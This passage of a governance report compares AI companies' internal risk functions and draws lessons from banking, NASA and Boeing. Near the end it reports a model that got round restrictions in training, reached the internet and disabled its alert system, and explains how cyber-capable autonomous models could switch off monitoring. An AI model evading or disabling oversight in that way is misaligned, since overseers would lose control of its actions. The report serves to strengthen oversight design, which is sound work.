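The section makes OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for compliance in the United States and OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the EU code. The Irish company's board of directors oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes". OpenAI also says it conducts legal and compliance reviews of whether its risk management functions follow the framework. An appendix of the Preparedness Framework gives more detail on deployment decisions.

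This description identifies the oversight body that the EU code calls for and includes some information about monitoring. It does not identify the executives who own the risks, the executive who monitors them or the person who provides assurance. Legal and compliance reviews do not replace an internal audit. OpenAI may have assigned all these roles in the version it gives to the AI Office.

The Irish board oversees the company that formally provides OpenAI's models in Europe, so it could presumably refuse to offer one there. But other parts of OpenAI train and test the models, and the Irish directors depend on those parts for information. If the novice in the running example used a model that OpenAI had tested but not yet released, the Irish board might have had no occasion to examine it. The framework mainly covers released models, and extends to internal use only "in some cases", for risks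 from models that get round oversight.

The appendix that OpenAI refers to describes the SAG, the chief executive's power to decide and the board's power to reverse a decision. It is unclear whether the reference makes that procedure part of the framework that Californian law obliges OpenAI to follow. If it does, releasing a model without the reports that the Preparedness Framework requires might violate state law. If the reference only points to further reading, such a release would break OpenAI's own policy but perhaps not the law. A regulator could reasonably treat the procedure as part of the framework, because without the appendix the framework contains very little internal governance to enforce.

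The framework is more specific about who may propose changes to it, listing the SAG, the head of Safety Systems, the head of Preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. Within about two months, the heads of Safety Systems and Preparedness had both given up those posts. Safety Systems had an interim head, and OpenAI has not named a new head of Preparedness.

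It is unclear whether OpenAI has updated the list since May. An empty post would not by itself breach the framework, since the other officials can still propose changes. But if OpenAI has abolished the post, the May text no longer describes the company accurately. OpenAI promises to document and publish material updates within 30 days and to present them to the board's Safety and Security Committee and the Irish board. However, its legal department oversees the update process, including which changes the framework needs, and could plausibly treat one obsolete job title as immaterial. Dividing Preparedness work by subject was a much larger change, but the framework had never described how that work was organised.

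OpenAI must also assess at least once a year whether the framework is still adequate. The Californian law and the EU code both predate the July changes, so OpenAI should be able to correct the list at its next assessment.

Separate agreements bind OpenAI to a more specific structure. The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions in exchange for allowing its restructuring in 2025, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). The group considers the most important to be the rule that directors weigh only the mission in safety decisions. The Delaware conditions also specify the position of the Safety and Security Committee, so OpenAI faces firmer rules about its board than about the people who assess its models.

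### The White House accord

President Donald Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out the four "layers of controls and audits" that each company promised:

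1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team with the power to ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
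3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the same things.
4. An independent board committee that supervises all of this and makes sure that problems get fixed. Those who run the controls report to it, and so do the company's internal and external auditors.

The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it might "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but committed to the measures regardless.

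The accord is voluntary, but a company that publicly claims to have carried it out may take on some legal risk. If it announced an internal team that existed only on paper, California's attorney general might argue that it had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. If that argument succeeded, the company could be fined for the false statement, but not for failing to set up the team.

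The accord had no deadlines at first. The administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October and told AI companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force agreed deadlines with the six companies, which now included SpaceX in place of its subsidiary xAI.

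| What each company should have done | By the end of |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | December 2026 |
| Engaged an outside auditor | December 2026 |
| Announced how and when it will introduce technical controls | December 2026 |
| Adopted minimum standards for the controls | January 2027 |
| Held a compliance review by independent directors (a target only) | January 2027 |

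The last commitment is weaker than the others because the companies only "will aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House's wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The first board reviews may also have little to examine, because the meeting and the standards are due on the same day. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor could therefore start on time and still report long after the company had released the model in question.

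The accord is short, but it requires more of a company's internal structure than the state laws do. It requires an auditor and a role for the board, while California lets a company describe a process with neither. For OpenAI, the fourth layer could also restore something like the monthly reports to the board, which version 2 of its Preparedness Framework ended in 2025. But the accord does not define what makes an auditor or a committee independent, and it does not explicitly give the team, the auditor or the committee the power to stop a release.

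### Whether risk owners count as an internal team

A company that assigns biology, cyber and loss of control to separate leaders could try to present them as the internal team that the accord requires. The December wording makes this fairly easy because it calls for a team "to monitor model safety", which OpenAI's subject leaders and their staff presumably do already. A team need not be a separate department, and OpenAI's subject leaders share a manager.

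The September text is harder to satisfy because the team must ensure that all the controls work, which means checking other people's work. For example, OpenAI's biology leader might be responsible for the filter that blocks a novice's questions about pathogens. Running the filter is part of the first layer. If the same leader also decides whether the filter is good enough, nobody is performing the second layer for that risk, however many subject leaders the company has.

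The fourth layer supports this stricter reading because it refers to "internal and external auditors", although no earlier layer calls anyone an internal auditor. The drafters may have thought of the second-layer team as a kind of internal audit, or they may have used the term loosely, since the accord is not a statute and no court has to apply it.

Risk owners could still qualify if each checked another's subject, with the cyber leader examining the biology filter, for example, although colleagues who review each other may become lenient. A small group under the head of safety that built no safeguards and checked all of them would be better. It would need to check them all because the accord's team must also cover controls that protect against several risks at once, such as the internal agent monitoring that failed to cover the evaluations behind the Hugging Face attack.

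A dedicated team would not automatically qualify either. OpenAI's Preparedness team designed safeguards as well as tests, so the objection to the subject leaders would have applied to it too. Microsoft, which did not sign the accord, already separates the people who prepare a recommendation from its internal auditors. On the stricter reading, that separation matters more than how many safety teams a company has.

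### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI presented its new programme of outside assessors as a way to carry out the accord. On 12 September, before the accord existed, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. Anthropic had already made a similar promise. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI then published four areas and seven principles for this work, including time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them.

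OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November.

| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people inside OpenAI for four months, two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned |
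| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception | Six weeks from early December, a fuller assessment intended for 2027 |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, some for publication |

Assessors have considerable access compared with earlier outside testing. Depending on the task, they can examine training data, source code, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the staff responsible. Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' unedited reasoning and many records from earlier runs.

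Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the assessors' access is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also reports that if an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

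The rule about conversations is a serious restriction. Von Arx argued that employees tell outsiders what they are missing, and a worried employee is least likely to speak if the company has to know first. OpenAI needs some control over these conversations, because a casual one could reveal a security weakness or trade secrets. But the arrangement makes the assessors better suited to examining models and records than to finding out whether a manager ignored a warning.

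Apollo also cannot publish something it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a point, Apollo may tell readers so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo's terms, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), allow OpenAI to ask for confidential information to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these conditions publicly an essential part of the agreement.

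Transluce has given the clearest account of how disputes are handled. A disagreement about access or redactions goes first to its contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Transluce can also approach the committee directly if the normal route fails. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use, but the committee will receive the complete report. This gives the committee evidence unfiltered by management, which the other arrangements at OpenAI rarely do. OpenAI decides on each further request for access, so Transluce has no right to the access it wants. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

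OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". For the Transluce pilot, OpenAI approves the participating staff and can screen them for conflicts, security and confidentiality. Screening is reasonable when outsiders will handle sensitive models, but it also lets OpenAI reject people who would assess it. Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI supplies computing power, equipment and a workspace.

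Goodfire's main audience, by contrast, is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role closely resembles contract work. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make training safer, but it is a weaker candidate for the independent check in the accord's third layer.

METR's planned review of monitoring best fits that layer because it would test whether a control works as intended. The four assessments together still leave much of the accord uncovered. OpenAI says they focus at first on alignment and on safeguards during training and internal use. None of the announced assessments has biological misuse as its main subject, so an auditor would still have to check whether the filter meant to stop the novice works.

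## What banking, spaceflight and aviation show about independent risk functions

The White House accord and the EU code both assume that a company is safer if the people who check its risks are independent of those who gain by taking them. No study appears to have tested this by comparing AI companies, which would be difficult because there are few of them, they reorganise often, and none has yet caused the kind of disaster its risk staff exist to prevent. Older industries offer better evidence. Researchers can use figures that banks have published over decades to work out how each bank organised risk management and how badly it did in a crisis. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, investigators also looked at who had reported to whom.

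### Stronger risk functions and smaller losses

Many banks have a chief risk officer, an executive who oversees the risks of the whole business. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) examined whether American banks with strong and independent risk functions were less exposed to very large losses. They studied 72 listed bank holding companies, which held 78% of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007.

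The researchers combined six facts about each bank into a yearly index. Four were about the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer ranked as an executive, whether the officer was among the bank's five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. They used pay as a sign of the officer's power. The other two were about the board's risk committee: whether any of its independent members had worked in finance, and whether it met more often than the average committee.

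The study measured tail risk, the danger of large losses, as the average fall in a bank's shares on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. If a bank's index was higher by one standard deviation, a measure of how much banks differ, its tail risk the next year was about 5% lower, which would mean an average fall of 4.4% instead of 4.7%. Comparing each bank with itself in other years gave a reduction of about 13%, which would mean a fall of 4.1%.

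Banks with strong risk functions in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans and higher profits during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. Each standard deviation increase in the strength of a bank's risk function was associated with about 11% less tail risk. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of these differences. They did not find solid support for one possible explanation, that banks with stronger risk functions owned fewer risky mortgage securities. That difference was no longer statistically significant once they controlled more fully for bank size.

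The main difficulty is knowing what caused what. A cautious bank may both avoid dangerous trades and hire a powerful risk officer, in which case its caution explains both. A bank that plans to take large risks may also strengthen its controls first, which would make the controls look less useful than they are. Banks whose shares fell hardest in 1998, the year of the Russian financial crisis, had weaker risk functions over the following decade and did not strengthen them more than other banks did. This suggests that a bank's attitude to risk lasts a long time and shapes its controls.

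Ellul and Yerramilli tried to address this problem by predicting each bank's index from what other banks of similar size had done after 1998, since a bank's own caution was unlikely to explain its competitors' decisions. The link with lower tail risk remained. But banks of similar size also share regulators and markets, so this method cannot rule out every other explanation. The researchers conclude only that changes in a bank's appetite for risk cannot fully explain the result.

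### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A well-paid risk officer may still report to the person whose plans they question. *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared how 372 American banks were organised in 2006 with how their shares performed from July 2007 to December 2008. Its analysis of reporting lines covers only 85 of the larger banks, because the smaller ones published too little about them. Shares in those 85 banks lost 26% on average.

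Banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board had returns 24 to 33 percentage points higher than otherwise similar banks, depending on which other factors the researchers controlled for. Returns were 28 to 37 points lower at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. Profits showed the same pattern. Aebi and colleagues suggest that a chief executive who wants growth may give too little attention to an officer who wants to limit risk.

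These differences are very large, but they depend on only a few banks. The officer reported to the board at seven of the 85 and to the chief executive at six, so one or two unusual banks in either group could account for much of the gap. The reporting lines predate the crisis, so the crisis cannot have caused them. However, the researchers acknowledge that some other feature of these banks might explain the result and that they could not reliably rule this out. They also measured shareholders' losses, which are only a rough guide to how risky a bank's business was.

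Formal positions seemed to matter less. Banks whose chief risk officer sat on the executive board did no better than others. Banks with a risk committee had lower returns, although each extra committee meeting was associated with higher returns. On the study's figures, the two effects cancelled out at six or seven meetings a year, but the typical committee met about four times.

Independent directors did not clearly help either, and in some comparisons banks with more of them did worse. Aebi and colleagues suggest that boards had pushed banks to make more money for shareholders, and that this encouraged risks that later went wrong. A director can therefore be independent of management and still want the company to take the risk. The same could be true at any AI company whose board represents investors.

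### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave researchers a better way to separate cause from effect. It required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer as well. Some banks already had them. If the committee or the officer reduced risk, risk should have fallen more at the banks that had to add one.

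*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 94 banks between 2005 and 2015. Risk fell across the industry after the law passed, but it did not fall further at the banks that had to add a committee. There was weak evidence that adding a chief risk officer increased risk. A comparison of banks just above and just below each size threshold again showed no effect. The journal version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), also reports no evidence of a causal effect.

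One possible reason is that banks appointed people to satisfy the regulator and gave them little power. Another is that the new officers and committee members lacked the skill to catch serious problems. Balasubramanyan and colleagues also cite research by Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, who found that banks used more derivatives, financial contracts that can carry large risks, after hiring a chief risk officer. Those researchers attributed the increase to "moral licensing", the tendency to feel freer to take risks after doing something responsible.

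*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* reports a similar result for committees. Banks that had to create one under the act did not become less risky, but banks that had set one up voluntarily were less risky, especially if its members had expertise in risk. Interviews for the study indicated that the committees monitored management and did not simply approve its plans. The banks with voluntary committees may have been more careful to begin with, or a committee may work only where management is willing to listen to it.

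These results mostly concern whether a committee or an officer existed, so they do not refute the earlier studies. Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much power the officer seemed to have, and Aebi and colleagues looked at whom the officer reported to. Dodd-Frank required the officer to report to both the chief executive and the risk committee, but Balasubramanyan and colleagues could not tell from banks' public filings whether banks complied. The evidence is therefore weakest for requiring a company to have a certain post or team, which is the kind of requirement that is easiest to write into a law or a voluntary accord.

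### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" trades, made by its chief investment office in London. The bank already had a board risk committee and a chief risk officer (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012).

The bank also limited how much the office could risk. In January 2012 the office exceeded its limit on value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. At the end of that month the bank began using a new model that roughly halved the estimate, which put the office back under its limit without reducing its trades. The bank later abandoned the model.

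Another measure gave a much clearer warning, projecting in February 2012 that the bank could lose $6.3 billion on the trades, close to the eventual loss. A senior risk manager dismissed the figure as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. This detail comes from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), for which staff conducted more than 50 interviews and reviewed 90,000 documents. Senator Carl Levin, who chaired the subcommittee, told reporters that the trading operation had "ignored limits on risk-taking, hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public" (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

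A risk manager, not a trader, rejected the estimate, and a separate reporting line would not have helped if the manager sincerely thought the model was wrong. Risk models do sometimes produce absurd figures, and a bank could do little business if it stopped trading each time. But JPMorgan accepted a new model that made the trades look safer, while one of its staff dismissed a measure that made them look much riskier. An AI company that changes a test's threshold after an unwelcome result could make the same mistake, so whoever approves the change needs technical knowledge as well as independence.

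### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. During launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the external fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to regard these strikes as a maintenance problem.

The official inquiry examined NASA's organisation as well as the foam. It found a "broken safety culture", in which cost and schedule took priority over safety, and similarities to the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal. NASA's safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for their funding and had little capacity to carry out detailed analyses of their own. Programme engineers had more data in meetings, so safety staff could usually only accept the programme's analysis or object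 with little evidence. The shuttle's budget and workforce had also shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent technical authority, an independent safety programme, and a reorganised office to coordinate the parts of the shuttle. The technical authority would maintain the shuttle's technical standards, and only it could grant waivers, which allow a flight that doesn't meet a standard. It would also analyse hazards, decide which events counted as anomalies and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch, according to the recommendation as published in Spaceflight Now.

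If the authority had existed earlier, shuttle managers could not have decided by themselves that falling foam was routine. Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told reporters, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board went further than the second line of the three lines model, because it wanted to take certain decisions away from the managers altogether.

The board also wanted to protect the authority's funding by having NASA headquarters provide it directly. The authority "should have no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost" (from a NASA page about the accident). An authority without these responsibilities may be too ready to refuse a waiver, but the board evidently considered this the smaller danger.

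NASA could resume flights before it had finished reorganising, but it first had to prepare a detailed plan. The board also asked for annual progress reports to Congress. It wanted both because it believed that people become less careful as an accident recedes. It had no confidence that the shuttle could fly safely for more than a few years on "renewed post-accident vigilance" alone. The parallels with the Challenger accident 17 years earlier supported this view.

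In response, NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center, which drew on specialists from across the country. NASA's return-to-flight plan (2004) described the centre as providing independent testing, analysis and review. This addressed the safety staff's lack of analytical capacity but did not necessarily give the centre control over waivers. NASA later created formal technical authorities outside programme management, which came closer to what the board had proposed.

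An accident inquiry is weaker evidence than a comparison of many organisations. Investigators know the outcome and look for faults that would explain it, and the same structure had also produced many successful flights. However, they could see how dependence on the programme affected what safety staff knew and what they could argue in a particular meeting, which the bank studies could not show.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

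Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, faulty data from a single sensor led a new flight-control system, MCAS, to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Investigators examined how Boeing had organised its engineers and how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had approved the design.

The FAA lets some employees of aircraft makers approve parts of a design on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything itself. Gates (2019) reported in The Seattle Times that FAA managers had pressed their own safety engineers to delegate more of the 737 MAX assessment to Boeing and to approve the results quickly. Boeing's safety analysis of MCAS had crucial flaws. According to HeraldNet, an international panel of regulators later found signs that Boeing had put "undue pressures" on some of the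 employees with this delegated authority. The panel also found that the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the aircraft, and that they knew too little about MCAS.

Those Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. Their legal authority did not protect them from their managers, and the FAA knew too little about MCAS to make up for this. Delegation was only part of the problem. Employees who know a design well can spot errors that an outsider would miss, but they need an outside body that understands their work and will support them if they refuse approval.

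The inquiries also showed that approval by a named signatory can be a weak check. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* concluded that oversight of MCAS was fragmented and that the chief project engineer of the 737 MAX approved the system without fully understanding it.

Until 2019, most Boeing engineers reported through the business units that built and sold the aircraft, as the company confirmed to FlightGlobal. An engineer who wanted to delay a design might therefore have had to persuade a manager whose unit would lose money from the delay. After a five-month review, Boeing's board recommended changing this reporting structure and creating a central safety organisation, and the company announced both changes in September 2019 (Boeing, 2019).

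| | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers report to | The heads of their business units | The chief engineer, who reports to the chief executive |
| Safety staff work in | Teams spread across several business and operating units | One Product and Services Safety organisation |
| Head of safety reports to | No single head for the whole company | The chief engineer and a committee of the board |

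Under the joint reporting line that Business Jet Traveler described, Beth Pasztor, the head of the new safety organisation, could take a concern to directors without first convincing the chief executive. Ordinary engineers had no such route. Their reporting line bypassed the business units but still ended with the chief executive, and Aebi and colleagues found worse results where risk officers reported that way. However, a chief engineer's job differs from a chief risk officer's because it includes helping to build the product, not mainly checking other people's work.

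It is hard to tell how much the change improved safety. FlightGlobal reported in 2023 that Boeing credited Greg Hyslop, the chief engineer who led the realignment, with giving engineers more power. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX 9 in flight because the aircraft had left the factory without the bolts that hold the panel in place. The blowout resulted from a manufacturing error, so it is not evidence that the new reporting line for engineers had failed, but it shows that fixing one reporting line does not fix safety throughout a company.

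Boeing has also brought engineering oversight and innovation back together. In 2019 the board wanted the chief engineer to concentrate mainly on engineering and another senior leader to take charge of new technology and tools, according to Australian Aviation (2019). In March 2026 the company merged its technology teams with the Functional Chief Engineer office under a new chief technology officer. Boeing (2026) said this would let engineers work more closely with innovators and develop their skills. The announcement does not mention any change in whom the engineers report to, and the chief engineer still leads the whole function, which has more than 64,000 engineers according to Boeing's *Executive Biography of Howard McKenzie*. OpenAI's merger of its safety and research teams involved a similar trade-off.

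### Where the comparison breaks down

AI companies do not have a long record of accidents from which to calculate how much a risk function helps. Ellul and Yerramilli could use about 250 trading days a year for each bank. Columbia's last flight was the shuttle programme's 113th and the second to end in the loss of the crew. Two losses are few, but they were enough to show that the danger was real. In AI, near misses such as the attack on Hugging Face can help, but companies find and disclose them unevenly, so a company that reports many incidents may simply have better monitoring.

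AI companies also lack settled standards. NASA's technical authority could refuse a waiver because the shuttle had failed to meet a written standard. AI companies mostly write their own thresholds and tests, so an independent authority would have to develop much of the standard before it could enforce it. It would need some of the company's best researchers for this, and they are often the people who built the model.

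The most important difference may be that neither the United States nor the European Union requires a company to obtain a licence before releasing a general-purpose AI model. By contrast, a regulator must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers, and bank supervisors can inspect a bank's books and restrict its business. When a risk officer or an engineer objects, these authorities can in principle take up the objection. Internal assessors at an AI company therefore have less outside support than their counterparts at a bank or an aircraft maker, which makes their independence more valuable but also harder to maintain.

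Banks and AI companies also differ in whom their failures harm. A bank's shareholders lose money when its trades go wrong, so they have some reason to want a strong risk officer, though deposit insurance and the hope of a government rescue weaken it. The victims of an attack with an AI-designed pathogen would mostly be people with no connection to the company that built the model. A bank can also survive a bad year and learn from it, as JPMorgan did after losing $6 billion. For the gravest risks that AI companies assess, even one failure could be too many, and a risk function that made such failures 13% less likely would still leave most of the danger.

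## Accountability and independence compared across the companies

Anthropic most clearly identifies who is accountable for judgements about catastrophic risk. OpenAI has the most independent body with the power to stop a release, and Microsoft places its process under ordinary internal audit. None of the six companies has shown that it combines clear accountability, an independent body that can stop a release, and internal audit of the process.

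### The same questions for six companies

The table gives the latest arrangement each company has made public. "Unknown" means outsiders cannot tell, though employees may well know the answer. Each company pays its own internal assessors.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff under separate subject leaders, and some outsiders | Mainly the Frontier Red Team and the Alignment team | Its own staff, and some outside firms | Unknown | Researchers inside and outside Meta | Staff in an unknown unit |
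| Who combines results across subjects? | Unknown below the SAG, probably the head of safety | Unnamed experts, who draft the Risk Report | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unnamed staff, who write a recommendation |
| Who decides on release? | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum | Unknown | Unnamed senior leaders | Executives in charge of AI governance, or delegates |
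| Who appoints the assessors or reviewers? | Leadership appoints the SAG | Unknown for the officer | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Who can overrule the decision? | The board and its safety committee | Presumably the board, most of which the trust elects | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown, though the board has oversight |
| Who audits the process? | No internal audit described; outsiders assess selected topics | An outside reviewer, about once a year | The company itself, once a year | Legal and compliance staff | Unknown | Internal audit |
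| What does the company publish? | Framework and system cards | Policy, Risk Reports and system cards | Framework, model cards and some full reports | Framework, without its numerical limits | Framework and some test results | Framework |

The table leaves out the outside auditors that the White House accord requires of every company here except Microsoft.

The row on combining results has some of the largest gaps. The task of combining them is easy to leave unassigned because the assessors for each subject can finish their own work without it.

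Accountability also requires consequences, but the companies have published little about them. OpenAI promises "appropriate and proportional corrective action" when it confirms that someone has broken its framework. That would cover a manager who skipped a test, but not one who read the evidence carefully and reached the wrong conclusion. Punishing honest mistakes could make assessors hide their doubts, so a company might reasonably choose a milder consequence, such as removing approval power from someone whose judgements are repeatedly wrong.

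### The case for distributing the work

A company that spreads assessment among its technical teams can put a specialist in charge of each subject. Few people can judge both whether a model would help a novice grow a pathogen and whether it could break into a hospital's network, so a small central team may have to rely on generalists or consultants for one of these questions.

Distributing responsibility also helps with timing. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI commits to starting work on safeguards once a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even without a formal finding. Somebody has to notice that likelihood first, and someone who works alongside the training team is well placed to do so.

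A central team can also become a bottleneck. Schuett (2023) notes in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further development before it released GPT-4. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major releases now come about every 110 days. A team that took six months over each model would still be testing one when the next arrived, whereas several subject owners can work in parallel and set their own priorities.

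Separate owners also find it harder to shift blame than members of a large team, who can each say that the team agreed.

Defenders of a dedicated team would reply that people who work alongside the developers may pick up their optimism as well as their knowledge. Schuett observes that a model's developers often test it too. They have strong reasons to launch quickly, so they might unknowingly play down a worrying result. A single owner may also lack the power to delay a launch, and would then take the blame for someone else's decision.

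The bottleneck argument also has a weakness, because dividing the team does not increase the number of biologists. If testing delays a launch, a company can instead hire more testers or launch less often.

### The case for a dedicated team

Members of a dedicated team see the evidence on every subject, so they can compare standards and notice how risks interact. If the cyber tests have a much more lenient pass mark than the biology tests, someone who works on both is likely to ask why.

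A dedicated team can also counter commercial pressure at launch meetings. Product managers can point to waiting customers and revenue the company will lose, while the person asking for another month of tests can usually point only to a possible harm. It helps if that person leads a department and has colleagues who have checked the evidence.

Career incentives also affect independence. A biologist in a product group who delays a launch may cause their manager to miss a target, and that manager may decide the biologist's promotion. In a dedicated team, the manager can reward a well-founded objection as good work.

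Supporters of distribution reply that a safety team's members hold shares in the same company and ultimately work for the same chief executive. They also argue that a small team has few senior posts, so ambitious people may have to leave it to advance. OpenAI's first three heads of Preparedness all moved to other jobs in the company. A separate department may also encourage engineers to leave safety to others.

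A dedicated team may not last either. A chief executive can close one with a single decision, though outsiders may hear about the closure. Duties that many people share are harder to abolish all at once, but they can shrink slowly as each person finds more urgent work, possibly without anyone noticing.

The arguments concern different parts of the work, so they conflict less than they appear to. Working closely with the developers helps most with spotting new abilities and building safeguards, while distance from them helps most with judging the results. Schuett mentions an arrangement that uses both. Developers test a model throughout training, and before release a separate team runs "assurance evaluations" with questions the developers have not seen. This prevents the developers from tuning the model to those questions, even by accident.

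### When cyber ability undermines the other safeguards

OpenAI uses "long-range autonomy" to mean the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a whole cyberattack, without human direction. In a model rated High for cyber, this ability could defeat the monitoring the company relies on to track every other risk.

Suppose that OpenAI's subject leaders report on a new model as follows:

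1. The biology leader finds that the model could help a novice make a weapon. Refusals stop most such requests and monitoring catches the rest within an hour, so the residual risk is acceptable.
2. The cyber leader rates the model High. Only verified customers can use its hacking abilities, so the residual risk is acceptable.
3. The self-improvement leader finds that the model is below High and recommends nothing further.

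Meanwhile, researchers find that the model can work unaided for three days. All four findings could be correct and the model could still be unsafe to release, because the biology leader's conclusion depends on monitoring that the model may be able to switch off. The model would do this only if it disobeyed its instructions or if a user got it to attack the system it runs on, but the biology leader's report covers neither possibility.

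Each leader has an understandable reason to miss this. The biology leader treats monitoring as a service that another team provides, and the cyber leader thinks mainly about attacks on outside victims. The leaders' areas that OpenAI named in August 2026 did not include long-range autonomy, because version 2 lists it only as a "Research Category", a capability that the company studies but does not measure before each release. Version 2 has three tracked categories and five research categories, which makes 28 possible pairs. Most are probably harmless, but somebody has to identify the ones that are not.

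Il Post's *Cosa ha raccontato il responsabile della sicurezza di OpenAI* (2026) describes a small case of this kind at OpenAI, in which a model got around restrictions during an offline training exercise and reached the internet. The model had disabled the system that should have raised the alert, but a person noticed after three minutes and intervened.

OpenAI's Safeguards Reports already match each route to severe harm with the safeguards that block it. It would help if the reports also had to list the abilities that would defeat each safeguard. The biology report would then contain the line "monitoring fails if the model can attack our servers", and anyone who went on to read the cyber report would see the problem.

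Testing can catch it too. One method OpenAI lists is the "canary evaluation", in which testers let a model attack simpler and weaker versions of the company's own security controls. If the model defeats these, the company gets a warning before the model can defeat the real ones. OpenAI also suggests storing records of a model's actions in a database that nobody can edit, so a model that evaded the monitors would still leave traces.

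The SAG is the last group before leadership that should see all the evidence. It receives the Capabilities Report and reviews of the research categories, and it can consult independent experts. Asking which of these safeguards would still work if the cyber leader is right would expose the problem, but a busy committee may not ask unless a report prompts it to.

A dedicated team would be more likely to notice the connection, because its biologists and cyber specialists would work on the same document. They could still miss it, since OpenAI had a dedicated team and did not connect its warnings before the Hugging Face attack. A list of what each safeguard depends on would therefore be useful under either design.

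### How much a second reviewer adds

Companies often respond to a missed problem by adding another reviewer. How much this helps depends on whether the two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose a company's plans for a new model contain 100 flaws and the first reviewer misses 20 of them. If the second reviewer misses 30% of flaws, and the two reviewers' errors are unrelated, 6 flaws are left.

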